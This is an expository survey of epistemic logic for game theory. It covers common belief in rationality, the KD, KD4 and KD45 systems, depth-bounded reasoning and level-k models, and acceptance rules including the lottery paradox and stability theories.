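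Bonanno and Nehring's earlier paper, *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief* (1995), identifies when common belief has all the properties of KD45, namely when people are "not too mistaken in their beliefs about common beliefs". *Varieties* shows that, given D and axiom 5, the counterpart of axiom 5 holds for common belief exactly when B_i(B_*(A)) → B_*(A) holds, that is, when whatever a player believes to be common belief is common belief.

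### Common belief in rationality

Game theorists often ask what players will choose if they are rational and this is common knowledge. Giacomo Bonanno compares the answer with the one for common belief in a chapter of Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*. The players rank outcomes but do not assign probabilities. Their beliefs satisfy KD45, and their knowledge also satisfies T. Each player chooses exactly one strategy and believes that she chooses it. Axiom D therefore rules out false beliefs about her own choice. If she chose one strategy but believed she was choosing another, she would believe both that she was choosing the other strategy and that she was not. She can still be wrong about what the others choose.

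Bonanno defines two notions of rationality:

- A player is weakly rational if there is no other strategy that she believes to be better than the one she chooses.
- A player is strongly rational if there is no other strategy that she believes to be at least as good as the one she chooses and also considers possibly better.

Strong rationality implies weak rationality, and the proof uses D. A player who believes that another strategy is better also believes that it is at least as good and, by D, considers it possible that the strategy is better.

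If it is common belief at some world that all players are weakly rational, the strategies they choose there survive the iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. This procedure removes every strategy that is worse than another single strategy whatever the other players do, then repeats the step in the smaller game until no more strategies can be removed. Conversely, for every combination of surviving strategies there is a model in which the players choose it and their weak rationality is common knowledge. Common belief and common knowledge of weak rationality therefore have the same implications for which strategies players choose. In the standard example, the procedure removes R and then D, which leaves (U, L).

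The proof shows how a conclusion about actual choices can follow from beliefs that may be false. At every world reachable from the actual one, all players are weakly rational, so nobody chooses a strictly dominated strategy there. This also holds at every world a player considers possible from a reachable world. She therefore considers possible only worlds where the others choose strategies that survive the first round, so she chooses one that survives the second, and so on. The actual world may not be among the reachable worlds, but by seriality each player considers at least one world possible at the actual one. She makes the same choice at both because she is right about her own choice, so her actual strategy survives too. This half of the result needs D but neither T nor the introspection axioms.

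The result does require correct beliefs about the payoffs, which Bonanno's models ensure by keeping the payoffs the same at every world. In the earlier example, player 1 chose U because she misjudged player 2's payoffs. Both players were weakly rational, and this was common belief between them. But they chose (U, R), and only (D, R) survives elimination in the game with the actual payoffs.

**Strong rationality.** Here the relevant procedure deletes pairs of strategies. A pair is inferior, relative to the pairs that remain, if one player has another strategy that meets two conditions. It is better against what the other player chooses in that pair, and it is at least as good against everything else that the remaining pairs combine with her present strategy. If it is common knowledge that both players are strongly rational, the pair they choose survives the iterated deletion of inferior pairs.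 Conversely, for each surviving pair there is a model in which they choose it and have this common knowledge. The theorem covers games with any number of players. It fails if common belief replaces common knowledge, as Bonanno shows with this game:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the players choose (b, d). This pair is inferior, because a would give player 1 more against d and the same against c. Player 1 is strongly rational only if she believes that player 2 will choose c, since otherwise she would consider it possible that a is better. Likewise, player 2 must believe that player 1 will choose b, since c would be better for him against a and equally good against b.

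These beliefs are compatible with common belief in strong rationality. Player 2 considers only the actual world possible, while the only world player 1 considers possible is one where they choose (b, c). In that world, both players consider only that world possible, and both are strongly rational there too. Player 1 gets 0 because she is wrong about player 2. Under the truth axiom T, she would have to consider the actual world possible, and b would no longer be strongly rational.

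T makes no difference to the theorem for weak rationality. A strictly dominated strategy is worse at every world, so it does not matter which worlds a player considers possible. In an inferior pair, however, a strategy may be worse only at the actual world, and a player with false beliefs can fail to consider that world possible.

### Common belief that nobody is wrong

In this example player 2 believes, correctly, that player 1 is mistaken. We could exclude such cases by assuming common belief that nobody has any false beliefs. This is weaker than T, since it restricts only the worlds that can be reached from the actual one. Robert Stalnaker used it in 1994 to define strong rationalizability, which combines it with common belief in rationality. Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *On Stalnaker's Notion of Strong Rationalizability and Nash Equilibrium*, state the two results that Stalnaker proposed:

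- In games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves, strongly rationalizable players follow the same path of play as in some Nash equilibrium.
- In games where players choose simultaneously, a combination of strategies is strongly rationalizable if and only if it survives the iterated deletion of inferior combinations.

They give counterexamples to both and prove a corrected version of one of them.

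A small game from Bonanno's chapter shows how the second claim can fail for strong rationality as defined above:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Only (b, c) and (a, d) survive the deletion of inferior pairs. Suppose player 1 chooses a because she believes it is common belief that they will choose (a, d), while player 2 chooses c because he believes it is common belief that they will choose (b, c). This is the structure of *Konnyaku Mondo*. At the world each player considers possible, both players are strongly rational and have only true beliefs. So it is common belief that both are strongly rational and that neither is wrong. But they choose (a, c), which is inferior, and both get 0. If their actual beliefs were also true, the theorem for common knowledge would apply.

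Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *Assessing the Truth Axiom under Incomplete Information*, use betting and a condition of caution to examine whether it is reasonable to assume common belief that nobody is wrong. Their *Intersubjective Consistency* explains the betting argument. Suppose it is common belief that player 1 is certain it will not rain and that player 2 considers rain possible. Player 2 can then offer to pay a large amount if it stays dry in return for an extremely large payment if it rains. Player 1 will accept, and if utility has no upper limit, neither do the expected gains from such bets. Yet people do not usually expect unlimited gains from betting with one another. Ruling out such gains requires less than common belief that nobody is wrong. It requires only that the players do not have a common belief that they lack this common belief.

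Bonanno and Nehring add caution to this condition, using separate operators for belief and for a stronger attitude that they call knowledge. A player is cautious if she believes something to be common belief only when she knows that it is. If the betting condition holds and the players' caution is common knowledge, it is common belief that nobody has false beliefs. A third assumption, that it is common knowledge that only true statements are ever common belief, goes too far because it makes each player's beliefs coincide with her knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring find this assumption the least plausible of the three, and the friends at the closed café are a simple counterexample to it.

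### Is the KD operator knowledge?

In ordinary usage, Kaneko and Nagashima are wrong to read their operator as "knows". Nobody would say that player 1 knew player 2 would choose L if player 2 then chose R. Philosophers generally agree that knowledge must be true, a requirement that Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, calls the "principle of veracity". The choice of word also affects how readers understand theorems. For example, Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, use reflexive relations to define common knowledge of rationality, so T holds. A reader who applied this sense of "common knowledge" to a KD operator would expect strongly rational players to avoid inferior pairs, but they may not.

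A theory of choice can still do without T. In the example where player 1 misjudges player 2's payoffs, she has the same beliefs at w, where they are true, as at v, where they are false. Any decision that follows from her beliefs at one world therefore follows at the other, and the truth of those beliefs does not help explain why she chose U. Stalnaker takes a similar view of games in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he describes other people's acts as "just facts about an uncertain world", about which an agent has beliefs.

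Games in which players move in turn give another reason to prefer belief. Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), points out that deliberation involves asking what would happen in situations that the agent knows will never arise. A player may be certain that her opponent will stop at his first move and still need to plan for the case where he passes. He can pass if her certainty is belief but not if it is knowledge, and if he does pass, she has to revise her belief.

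The objection to calling the operator knowledge is therefore correct, but it does not count against using KD to explain decisions. Whether a player's beliefs are true matters when we ask what her decision will bring her, or which combination of strategies the players will end up with. An analyst who needs player 1 to be right about certain statements, such as those about her own payoffs, can assume B_1(A) → A for those statements alone. Necessitation does not apply to this assumption, so player 2 can still believe that player 1 is wrong about them.

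## Modifications of KD: introspection and limits on depth

An agent in KD can be wrong about her own beliefs as well as about the facts. Logicians have added introspection axioms to rule out errors about her own beliefs. KD also lets her have beliefs nested to any depth, which no real person has. Some modifications therefore limit this depth, called epistemic depth.

### KD4

KD4 is KD with axiom 4:

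B_i(A) → B_i(B_i(A))

Axiom 4 is valid on a frame if and only if the accessibility relation is transitive, meaning that if the agent considers v possible at w and u possible at v, she also considers u possible at w. Suppose the relation is transitive and B(A) is true at w. She considers any world she reaches from w in two steps possible at w, so A is true there, and B(B(A)) is true at w. If the relation is not transitive, some worlds w, v and u violate this condition. Let p be false at u and true everywhere else. Then B(p) is true at w but false at v, so B(B(p)) is false at w.

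By axiom 4, if Ann believes that it will rain, she believes that she believes it. Axioms 4 and D together also imply that if she believes that she lacks a belief, she does lack it. If she did believe A, then by 4 she would believe B(A), and by D she could not also believe ¬B(A).

She can still believe that she has a belief she does not have. Suppose that at w she considers v and u possible, and that at v and u she considers only u possible. This relation is serial and transitive. Let p be false only at v. At w she does not believe p, because she considers v possible. But she believes p at both v and u, so at w she believes that she believes it.

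The main objection to axiom 4 is that a single belief produces infinitely many, since B(A) implies B(B(A)), B(B(B(A))) and so on. Nobody goes through this series, but an agent in KD4 holds all of these beliefs at once. Some other logics let introspection take time. The objection is weaker if B stands for implicit belief, because each step concerns the same belief and requires no new information. Kaneko and Nagashima regard axiom 4 as a natural requirement for players.

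### KD45

KD45 adds axiom 5 as well:

¬B_i(A) → B_i(¬B_i(A))

The matching frame condition is that the relation is Euclidean, which means that if the agent considers both v and u possible at w, she considers u possible at v. In KD45 she therefore considers the same set of worlds possible at w as at every world in that set. The relation in the three-world example is not Euclidean, because she considers v possible at w but not at v itself.

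Axiom 5 matters for decision rules that refer to a lack of belief. Suppose Ann's rule is to take her umbrella whenever she has no opinion about the weather. To apply it, she has to recognise that she has no opinion. KD4 does not guarantee this, but KD45 does. Axiom 5 also prevents her from believing that she believes A when she does not. If she did not believe A, she would believe ¬B(A) by axiom 5, so by D she could not believe B(A). An agent in KD45 is therefore always right about whether she believes something, though what she believes about the weather may be false.

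The objection to axiom 5 is stronger than the one to axiom 4. To find out that she believes q, Ann only needs to derive q from her other beliefs. To find out that she does not believe r, she would have to show that no derivation from her beliefs ends in r. An outside analyst establishes this kind of claim with a countermodel. Kaneko and Nagashima leave axiom 5 out of their main system because it "requires metaknowledge". The axiom also fails for someone who has never thought about r, because she does not believe r but has no belief about whether she believes it.

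### Several agents

In the many-agent versions, every agent's accessibility relation meets the same conditions. Introspection covers only an agent's own beliefs. For example, in the first version of the two-world model from the background section, both players' relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean, yet at v player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 believes p.

A group's combined beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Murai, Liu and Sano (2026), in *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge*, study what an outside observer could conclude from the information of all members of a group. The group's accessibility relation links two worlds only if every member's relation does. This preserves transitivity and the Euclidean condition but not seriality. In *Konnyaku Mondo*, the monk considers only m possible at the actual world and Rokubei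 considers only r possible, so combining their beliefs leaves no possible world, and D fails for the pair although it holds for each man. Murai and colleagues report that one published axiomatization of KD45 with pooled belief wrongly included D for groups, and that a later work corrected it.

The table compares the systems, with S5, the usual logic of knowledge, added for reference.

| System | Axioms added to K | Accessibility relation | What the agent is always right about | Validity, one agent | Validity, two or more agents |
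|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | D | serial | nothing beyond logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| KD4 | D, 4 | serial, transitive | the beliefs she thinks she lacks | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| KD45 | D, 4, 5 | serial, transitive, Euclidean | all her beliefs and non-beliefs | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| S5 | T, 4, 5 | reflexive, transitive, Euclidean | her beliefs and the facts they concern | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

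The last two columns give the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a formula is valid. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The entries follow from results on satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true somewhere in some model. *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* (2022) collects these results, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain how they carry over to validity. Adding an operator for common knowledge to many-agent KD45 raises the problem's complexity to EXPTIME-complete.

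Halpern and Rêgo, in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, trace the difference in complexity between the one-agent systems to axiom 5. Its effect is easiest to see in the size of models. In KD45, B(A) has the same truth value at the actual world and at every world the agent considers possible. Preserving the truth value of a formula with m belief operators therefore takes at most m + 1 worlds, namely the actual world and, for each false B(A), one world where A is false. In KD, a fairly short formula can describe an agent who has no opinion about p_1, believes that she has no opinion about p_2, believes that she believes that she has no opinion about p_3, and so on. With further clauses that carry the earlier truth values forward, each step doubles the number of worlds.

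With two players, this advantage disappears, because beliefs can alternate between them and neither player's introspection shortens the series B_1(B_2(B_1(…))). Rejecting axiom 5 therefore does not increase the worst-case complexity for a game theorist. Axiom D sometimes makes satisfiability easier to decide. Hemaspaandra, in *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic*, considers formulas built only from atomic propositions, their negations, "and", belief and its dual ("she considers it possible that"). On serial frames, their satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time, while for K the same problem is co-NP-complete. An analyst can quickly check whether a list of beliefs in this form is consistent. The result does not cover theories with a decision criterion, because the criterion is a conditional.

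### The hierarchy of game logics

In many-agent KD4, necessitation makes every player believe, at every depth, that the others reason perfectly and are introspective, as it does with consistency in KD. Kaneko and Nagashima separate these assumptions by building the logic in stages. In the following example, p is "L is strictly dominant for player 2" and q is "L is a good decision for player 2".

**GL0** describes the logical ability of the outside investigator. It is classical predicate logic extended with conjunctions and disjunctions of infinitely many formulas. The infinite conjunctions let the investigator write "A is common knowledge" as a single formula, the conjunction of A, B_1(A), B_2(A), B_1(B_2(A)) and so on. The language of GL0 contains the belief operators, but GL0 has no axioms for them, so the investigator cannot derive B_2(q) from B_2(p) and B_2(p → q).

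**GLp** gives each player the investigator's logical ability. Its axioms state that each player believes the axioms of classical logic, can apply the corresponding rules, and has consistent beliefs. For example, B_2(q) follows from B_2(p) and B_2(p → q). Two further axioms, the Barcan axioms, cover infinite cases, such as when a player who believes every formula in a suitable infinite set also believes their conjunction.

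The main theorem about GLp is the faithful representation result. Let Γ be a set of formulas without free variables, let B_i(Γ) be the set of statements that i believes each of them, and write ⊢ with the name of a logic for derivability in it. Then:

B_i(Γ) ⊢_GLp B_i(A) if and only if Γ ⊢_GL0 A

The right-to-left proof puts B_i in front of every formula in the investigator's derivation of A. The other direction is harder, and Kaneko and Nagashima prove it using cut elimination, a theorem about the form of derivations. Since GL0 is complete, the player misses no classical consequence of her assumptions.

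The result also shows that player 1, who reasons perfectly about the game, cannot follow another player's reasoning. Her own reasoning matches GL0, which has no rules for belief. For example, if she believes B_2(p) and B_2(p → q), she does not conclude that player 2 believes q, because GL0 does not derive B_2(q) from these formulas.

**GL1** adds axiom 4 and each player's belief in her own logical and introspective abilities. With one player, GL1 coincides with an infinitary predicate version of KD4. With two players, it is much weaker and does not even prove that player 2 believes that player 1 believes the tautology A → (C → A). Player 1 still cannot derive B_2(q) in the example.

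Axiom 4 also ensures that if A is common knowledge, each player believes that it is. Kaneko and Nagashima define common knowledge using series of belief operators in which neighbouring operators belong to different players. For player 1 to believe that A is common knowledge, she must believe, among other things, that she believes that player 2 believes A. The definition does not include this formula, B_1(B_1(B_2(A))), but it does include B_1(B_2(A)), from which the formula follows by axiom 4.

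GL2, GL3 and the later logics add the players' beliefs about one another's abilities. In GL2, player 1 believes that player 2 can apply modus ponens, so she derives B_2(q) and can predict that he will regard L as a good decision. Player 2 needs GL3 to predict that she will reach this conclusion. In the limit, GLω, the players' abilities are common knowledge. With two or more players, GLω coincides with the infinitary predicate version of KD4. A parallel series without axiom 4 has the corresponding version of KD as its limit.

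The predicate part of these logics lets us distinguish "there is a strategy the decision-maker believes to be good" from "the decision-maker believes there is a good strategy". The first implies the second, but not the other way round. For example, Ann may be sure that either taking or leaving the umbrella is better without having a belief about which one.

Kaneko and Nagashima also prove that deleting all the belief operators from a valid derivation in any of GL1 to GLω leaves a valid derivation in GL0. So if a theory without its belief operators does not imply "U is a good decision", no player can derive it from the original theory, at any depth. Similarly, if a theory is consistent after the deletion, the original is consistent too. The converse fails, because {p, B_1(¬p)}, which describes a player with a false belief, is consistent but becomes the inconsistent set {p, ¬p} when the operator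 is deleted.

The infinitary language has uncountably many formulas. In *Small Infinitary Epistemic Logics*, Hu, Kaneko and Suzuki (2019) later developed a series of logics that starts from ordinary many-agent KD and adds only certain infinite conjunctions. The languages of these logics remain countable but can still express common knowledge and the infinite regress of beliefs.

### Limits on depth

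The logics GL1 to GLω differ in what players believe about one another's abilities, but all use the same language, in which beliefs can be nested to any depth. Suzuki and Kaneko (2002), in *Bounded interpersonal inferences and decision making*, restrict the nesting and look for the smallest structure of beliefs about beliefs that a player needs to predict and decide. Kaneko and Suzuki (2003), in *Epistemic models of shallow depths and decision making in games*, develop the models for this logic, GL_EF.

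Arthaud and Rinard (2023) explain the two subscripts in *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*. E is a set of chains of agents. If E contains (1,2), formulas can express player 1's beliefs about player 2's beliefs. F is a subset of E containing the chains along which players can draw inferences. If (1,2) is in E but not in F, player 1 can have beliefs about player 2's beliefs but cannot reason through their consequences, much like the player in GLp. The structure need not be symmetric. For example, player 1 may have to simulate player 2, while player 2 has a dominant strategy and no reason to think about player 1.

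A chain records whose beliefs are nested, while epistemic depth records only how many there are. Top, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic*, count changes of perspective instead, on the grounds that thinking about one's own beliefs does not require thinking about another mind. The three measures give different results:

| Formula | Epistemic depth | Chains | Changes of perspective |
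|---|---|---|---|
| B_1(B_1(p)) | 2 | (1,1) | 0 |
| B_1(p → B_2(q)) | 2 | (1) and (1,2) | 1 |
| B_1(q ∧ B_2(B_1(p))) | 3 | (1) and (1,2,1) | 2 |

The choice of measure matters for axiom 4. The axiom takes B_1(p) to B_1(B_1(p)), which raises the epistemic depth from 1 to 2 but involves no change of perspective.

A simpler way to limit KD is to set one bound, β, on the depth of every formula. Hu and Kaneko (2024) define KD_β in *Epistemic Logic of Reciprocal Empathy*. It has the same axioms and rules as KD, except that every formula in a proof must have depth β or less. KD_0 is classical propositional logic, KD_1 adds beliefs about facts, and KD_2 adds beliefs about those beliefs. The models are still ordinary serial models, and the bound restricts only the formulas evaluated in them.

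Hu and Kaneko prove soundness and completeness for a series of logics that starts with KD_0, KD_1 and KD_2 and adds an operator for reciprocal empathy from depth 3. They also show that raising the bound adds no new theorems among the formulas that the lower bound already allowed, so deeper beliefs are never needed to prove a shallower conclusion. This also means that an agent with bounded depth still believes every tautology the language can express and draws every consequence of her beliefs up to depth β. Suzuki (2013), in *Semantics for intuitionistic epistemic logics of shallow depths for game theory*, also replaces classical logic with the weaker intuitionistic logic. A player can then no longer take "A or not A" for granted, and her reasoning has to be constructive.

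In KD_β, all agents have the same bound on depth, and none of them can think about it. Arthaud and Rinard make depth a property of each agent at each world, so that an agent can be uncertain about another's depth or her own. They start from S5 and let an agent know A only if A is true at all the worlds she considers possible and her depth is at least that of A. An agent therefore needs one more level of depth to know that she knows A than to know A. Deciding satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, since the language allows agents of any depth. It becomes easier with a fixed bound on depth, because the number of worlds needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

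The muddy children puzzle shows how much depth a problem can require. Several children can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one forehead is muddy and then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if their own is. A muddy child who sees no mud knows at once that hers is. If two children are muddy, each works out at the second question that her own forehead is muddy, because otherwise the other would have known at the first. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least k − 1 and know that she does. This depth is sufficient if she also knows that there is another child with a depth of at least k − 2 who in turn knows of a suitable third child, and so on.

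### How deep people reason

In experiments, people generally reason about other minds no further than the second order, as in "she thinks that I think that p". Top and colleagues estimated the order with epistemic logic models, using data that Cedegao, Ham and Holliday had collected online. The 306 participants each played ten games of Aces and Eights with two computer players. The three players get two cards each from a deck of four aces and four eights. They see one another's cards but not their own, and they take turns announcing whether they know what they have. Suppose Ben sees that Carol has two eights, and Ann, who speaks first, says she does not know her cards. Ben can infer that he does not have two eights, because Ann would then have seen all four and known that she had two aces. Other games require longer chains of such inferences.

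Participants received $5, plus $0.50 for each game they solved. Top and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks, took too long, gave impossible answers or had recording errors in their data, which left 211 for the analysis. For each participant, they compared models with orders from 0 to 5 and a model of random guessing. On average, the best-fitting order matched 72% of a participant's decisions. The second order was the most common, accounting for an estimated share of over 35%. Fewer than 1% of participants fell under the guessing model.

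Each participant's order was chosen to fit the same decisions that were then counted, so the 72% is not a test on new data. The distribution of orders also depends on the model. Cedegao and colleagues had placed over 45% of the same participants at their level 1, but under a version of their model without random errors, over 40% are at level 2. Top and colleagues placed 14% at the fifth order, but participants could solve many of the hard games by always answering that they did not know. The data support a low limit for most people more strongly than any exact figure.

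These models are also not versions of KD. They start from S5, and seriality fails at the limit of a player's reasoning. A player of order 0 reasons as if the others considered no worlds possible, so from her point of view they know everything, including contradictions. KD_β avoids this problem because its language excludes formulas beyond the bound.

Behavioural economists usually describe limited reasoning with level-k models. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Suppose that level-0 players in the standard example choose each strategy with probability 1/2. At level 1, player 1 chooses D, because it gives her 2 on average and U gives her only 1, and player 2 chooses L, because it is dominant. At level 2, player 1 expects L and chooses U.

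At level 1, she chooses D either because she cannot simulate player 2's reasoning or because she can but believes that he chooses at random. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) uses epistemic game theory to separate these explanations. It treats a player's level as private information and specifies what a player at each level believes about the other player. The number of steps she reasons through is then separate from her level and has no upper limit in the model.

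They find that a player's behaviour matches the classic level-k prediction only if she reasons through at least k steps. They also show that if an analyst assumes only what level-k models have in common and leaves level-0 behaviour open, any strategy that is a best response to some belief remains possible, however high the player's level. In the standard example, player 1 may choose D even at level 5, because she may believe that she faces a level-0 player who always chooses R.

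Liu and Ziegler conclude that experimenters can interpret the levels they estimate as beliefs about opponents rather than as limits on reasoning. Which explanation is right determines whether a logical model of player 1 needs a tighter limit on depth or only different non-logical axioms. The explanations also predict different reactions to new information. If player 1 chose D because she doubted that player 2 could work out which strategy is dominant, she will switch to U when she learns that he can, but this information will not help her if she cannot follow his reasoning. In Aces and Eights, the participants knew that the computer players gave perfect answers. Those who believed this had no reason to expect shallow reasoning from the other players, so their mistakes are more likely to come from limits on their own reasoning.

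## Acceptance and its rules

In the logics considered so far, a player bases her decisions on her beliefs, but people also base decisions on things they do not believe. For example, a lawyer may believe that her client is guilty, yet choose her witnesses and plan her closing speech as if he were innocent.

A lawyer may believe that her client is guilty but take his innocence as a premise when she decides what to do. Philosophers say that she accepts his innocence. According to Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, and nobody can simply decide to have one, whereas acceptance is a choice that can be made for practical or moral reasons. It can also be limited to a context, so the lawyer can accept her client's innocence in court but not over dinner at home. Soter adds that acceptance takes effort, because the lawyer has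 to notice each time her belief in his guilt would affect her reasoning and block it, and she may slip when distracted.

L. Jonathan Cohen defined accepting p as having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", that is, of using p as a premise. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither mere supposition nor pretence. For example, Ann may believe that a new roof will cost between €8,000 and €12,000 but accept that it will cost €12,000 when she plans her budget, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. Robert Stalnaker used "acceptance" more broadly, for any way of treating a proposition as true, including belief.

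Cohen, Stalnaker and Bratman would all say that a lawyer who argues for her client's innocence without believing in it still accepts it. They disagree about a lawyer who does believe that her client is innocent and argues accordingly. For Cohen, she accepts his innocence because she uses it as a premise, whether or not she believes it. For Stalnaker, believing it is already a way of accepting it. On Soter's reading of Bratman, she reasons from her beliefs by default and acceptance is a departure from that default, so here her belief fully explains her reasoning and acceptance plays no part.

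A single KD operator cannot describe the first lawyer. If B stood for both attitudes, she would believe that her client is guilty and also that he is not, which axiom D rules out.

Accepting a strategy as good, which the formula I_i(s_i) represents, is the conclusion of a player's reasoning, whereas accepting a premise is its starting point. In the standard example, player 2 can accept L as good without accepting any prediction about player 1, because L is dominant. The two kinds of acceptance also follow different logical rules. If two strategies give a player the same payoff, she can consistently accept both as good, but she cannot consistently accept both that she will choose one and that she will choose the other.

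### A probability threshold

The lawyer's job gives her the premise, but player 1 must decide for herself whether to rely on the prediction that player 2 will choose L. If she can assign probabilities, a simple rule is to accept any proposition whose probability is above some threshold, such as 0.6. *The Lockean Thesis* (Silva 2024) discusses the corresponding view of belief.

Write Acc(A) for "she accepts A". Most of KD holds for this operator:

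- She accepts every tautology, because tautologies have probability 1.
- She never accepts a contradiction, because contradictions have probability 0.
- She never accepts both A and ¬A. Their probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot both be above 0.6. The same is true for any threshold of at least 1/2.
- If A logically implies C and she accepts A, she also accepts C, because C is at least as probable.

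The trouble comes from axiom K. Take a fair lottery with three tickets and exactly one winner, and let q_n be "ticket n loses". Suppose that Acc satisfies K and necessitation as well as the threshold rule:

1. Acc(q_1), Acc(q_2) and Acc(q_3). Each q_n has probability 2/3.
2. Acc(q_1 → (q_2 → (q_3 → (q_1 ∧ q_2 ∧ q_3)))). This follows by necessitation, since the formula inside is a tautology.
3. Acc(q_1 ∧ q_2 ∧ q_3). This follows from lines 1 and 2 by three uses of K.
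4. Acc(¬(q_1 ∧ q_2 ∧ q_3)). One ticket is certain to win.

She now accepts both that no ticket wins and that one does, so D fails. Henry Kyburg described this problem, the lottery paradox, in 1961.

Without K, the threshold rule never leads to line 3, because "no ticket wins" has probability 0. K fails because she accepts q_1 and q_1 → (q_1 ∧ q_2) but not q_1 ∧ q_2. The first has probability 2/3, and so does the second, which is false only if ticket 2 wins. But q_1 ∧ q_2 has probability 1/3. Any two propositions she accepts are compatible, and conflict arises only among three or more, whereas the agent in the earlier two-world model without K believed both p and ¬p.

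Raising the threshold can increase the number of propositions needed to produce a conflict, but it does not prevent one. If k propositions each have a probability above t, the probability that at least one is false is less than k(1 − t). They can therefore all be true together if k is at most 1/(1 − t), which allows up to two propositions at a threshold of 0.6 and up to a hundred at 0.99. The paradox still arises at 0.99 in a lottery with 101 tickets.

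A fixed threshold can also lead to a poor choice when only one premise is involved. Suppose player 1 in the standard example gives L a probability of 0.7. She accepts that player 2 will choose L, and U is the best response to L. But U's expected payoff is 1.4 and D's is 1.6. U is better only if the probability of L is above 3/4, and with other payoffs the cut-off would be different. So how probable a premise should be before she accepts it depends on the decision she wants to use it for.

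### Ways out of the lottery paradox

Kyburg's solution was to give up closure under conjunction, and therefore K. A person may then accept, for each ticket, that it will lose without accepting that they will all lose. The preface paradox, which Silva also discusses, supports this solution. Suppose an author writes a book of 200 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that they are all true is only about 13%, so she should expect at least one mistake, but it would be odd to tell her to withdraw every statement for that reason.

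But she can then no longer combine her premises. To predict player 2's choice, player 1 needs the premises that L is dominant for him and that he chooses a dominant strategy if he has one. If these are independent and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, she accepts each but not their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.56, so she cannot infer that he will choose L. She could estimate the probability of L directly and maximise her expected payoff, but then she would not need accepted premises.

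Another solution is to accept only what is certain. If A and A → C both have probability 1, so does C, and K holds. In a model with finitely many worlds, the worlds she considers possible are then exactly those with positive probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, there is always at least one such world, so the relation is serial and Acc satisfies KD. In the lottery, she accepts that one ticket wins but not that any particular ticket loses. However, this rule leaves her with very few premises. For example, a player 1 who gives L a probability of 0.999 does not accept L and so has no prediction to reason from.

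Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory allows the decision-maker to accept more. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 after she learns anything compatible with it that had a positive probability. If every world has positive probability, this means that each world where the proposition is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false put together. She picks one stable proposition and accepts whatever follows from it. Acc then satisfies K, because she accepts what is true at every world in a fixed set, and D, because that set is not empty.

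"Ticket 1 loses" is not stable, because its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if she learns that ticket 2 loses. So in the lottery she again accepts only that one ticket wins. But she can accept some uncertain claims. Suppose Ann gives dry weather a probability of 0.7, rain 0.2 and snow 0.1. "It will stay dry" is stable, since 0.7 is more than the combined 0.3 for rain and snow.

Stability depends on how finely Ann divides the possibilities. Suppose she also considers how two fair coins will land, which has nothing to do with the weather. Dry weather now covers four worlds with a probability of 0.175 each, and the worlds with rain or snow still add up to 0.3. "It will stay dry" is no longer stable, because its probability would fall to about 37% if she learned that either it will stay dry and both coins will land heads, or it will rain or snow. The test covers all possible evidence, including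 evidence that nobody is likely to get. With enough irrelevant distinctions, an agent who follows Leitgeb's rule can end up accepting little more than certainties. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that his theory may be too sceptical for real life.

That paper compares Leitgeb's theory with one by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly. In their theory, an agent considers the possible answers to a question, rules out every answer that is much less probable than the most probable one, and accepts whatever is true on all the remaining answers. Suppose "much less" means that the most probable answer is more than three times as probable. In the lottery, all three answers are equally probable, so the agent rules out none. Ann rules out rain and snow, since dry weather is 3.5 times as probable as rain and 7 times as probable as snow. The coins make no difference, because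 they divide every answer in the same proportions. K holds for the same reason as in Leitgeb's theory, and D holds because the most probable answer always remains.

A drawback of this rule is that acceptance depends on the question. Suppose 17 horses run in a race. The favourite has a 0.2 probability of winning, and each of the others has 0.05. If the question is which horse will win, the favourite is four times as probable as any other, so Ann accepts that it will win. If the question is whether the favourite will win, "no" is four times as probable as "yes", so she accepts that it will not, although her probabilities are the same. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, prove several theorems showing that, under their other conditions, requiring acceptance to be the same for every question makes it trivial.

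Dependence on the question is easier to defend for a player in a game than for someone betting on horses, because the player's obvious question is which strategy the other player will choose. Acting on what one accepts can still be dangerous. In the race, Ann accepts that the favourite will win although it will probably lose, and she could lose a lot of money if she bets on it.

### Acceptance relative to a context

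None of these rules fits the lawyer, because probability is not her reason for accepting her client's innocence. *The logic of acceptance: grounding institutions on agents' attitudes* (Lorini, Longin et al., 2009) presents a logic for cases like hers. Its aim is to explain how an institution's norms and rules can rest on what its members accept. *Logics of individual and collective intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) gives a full set of axioms.

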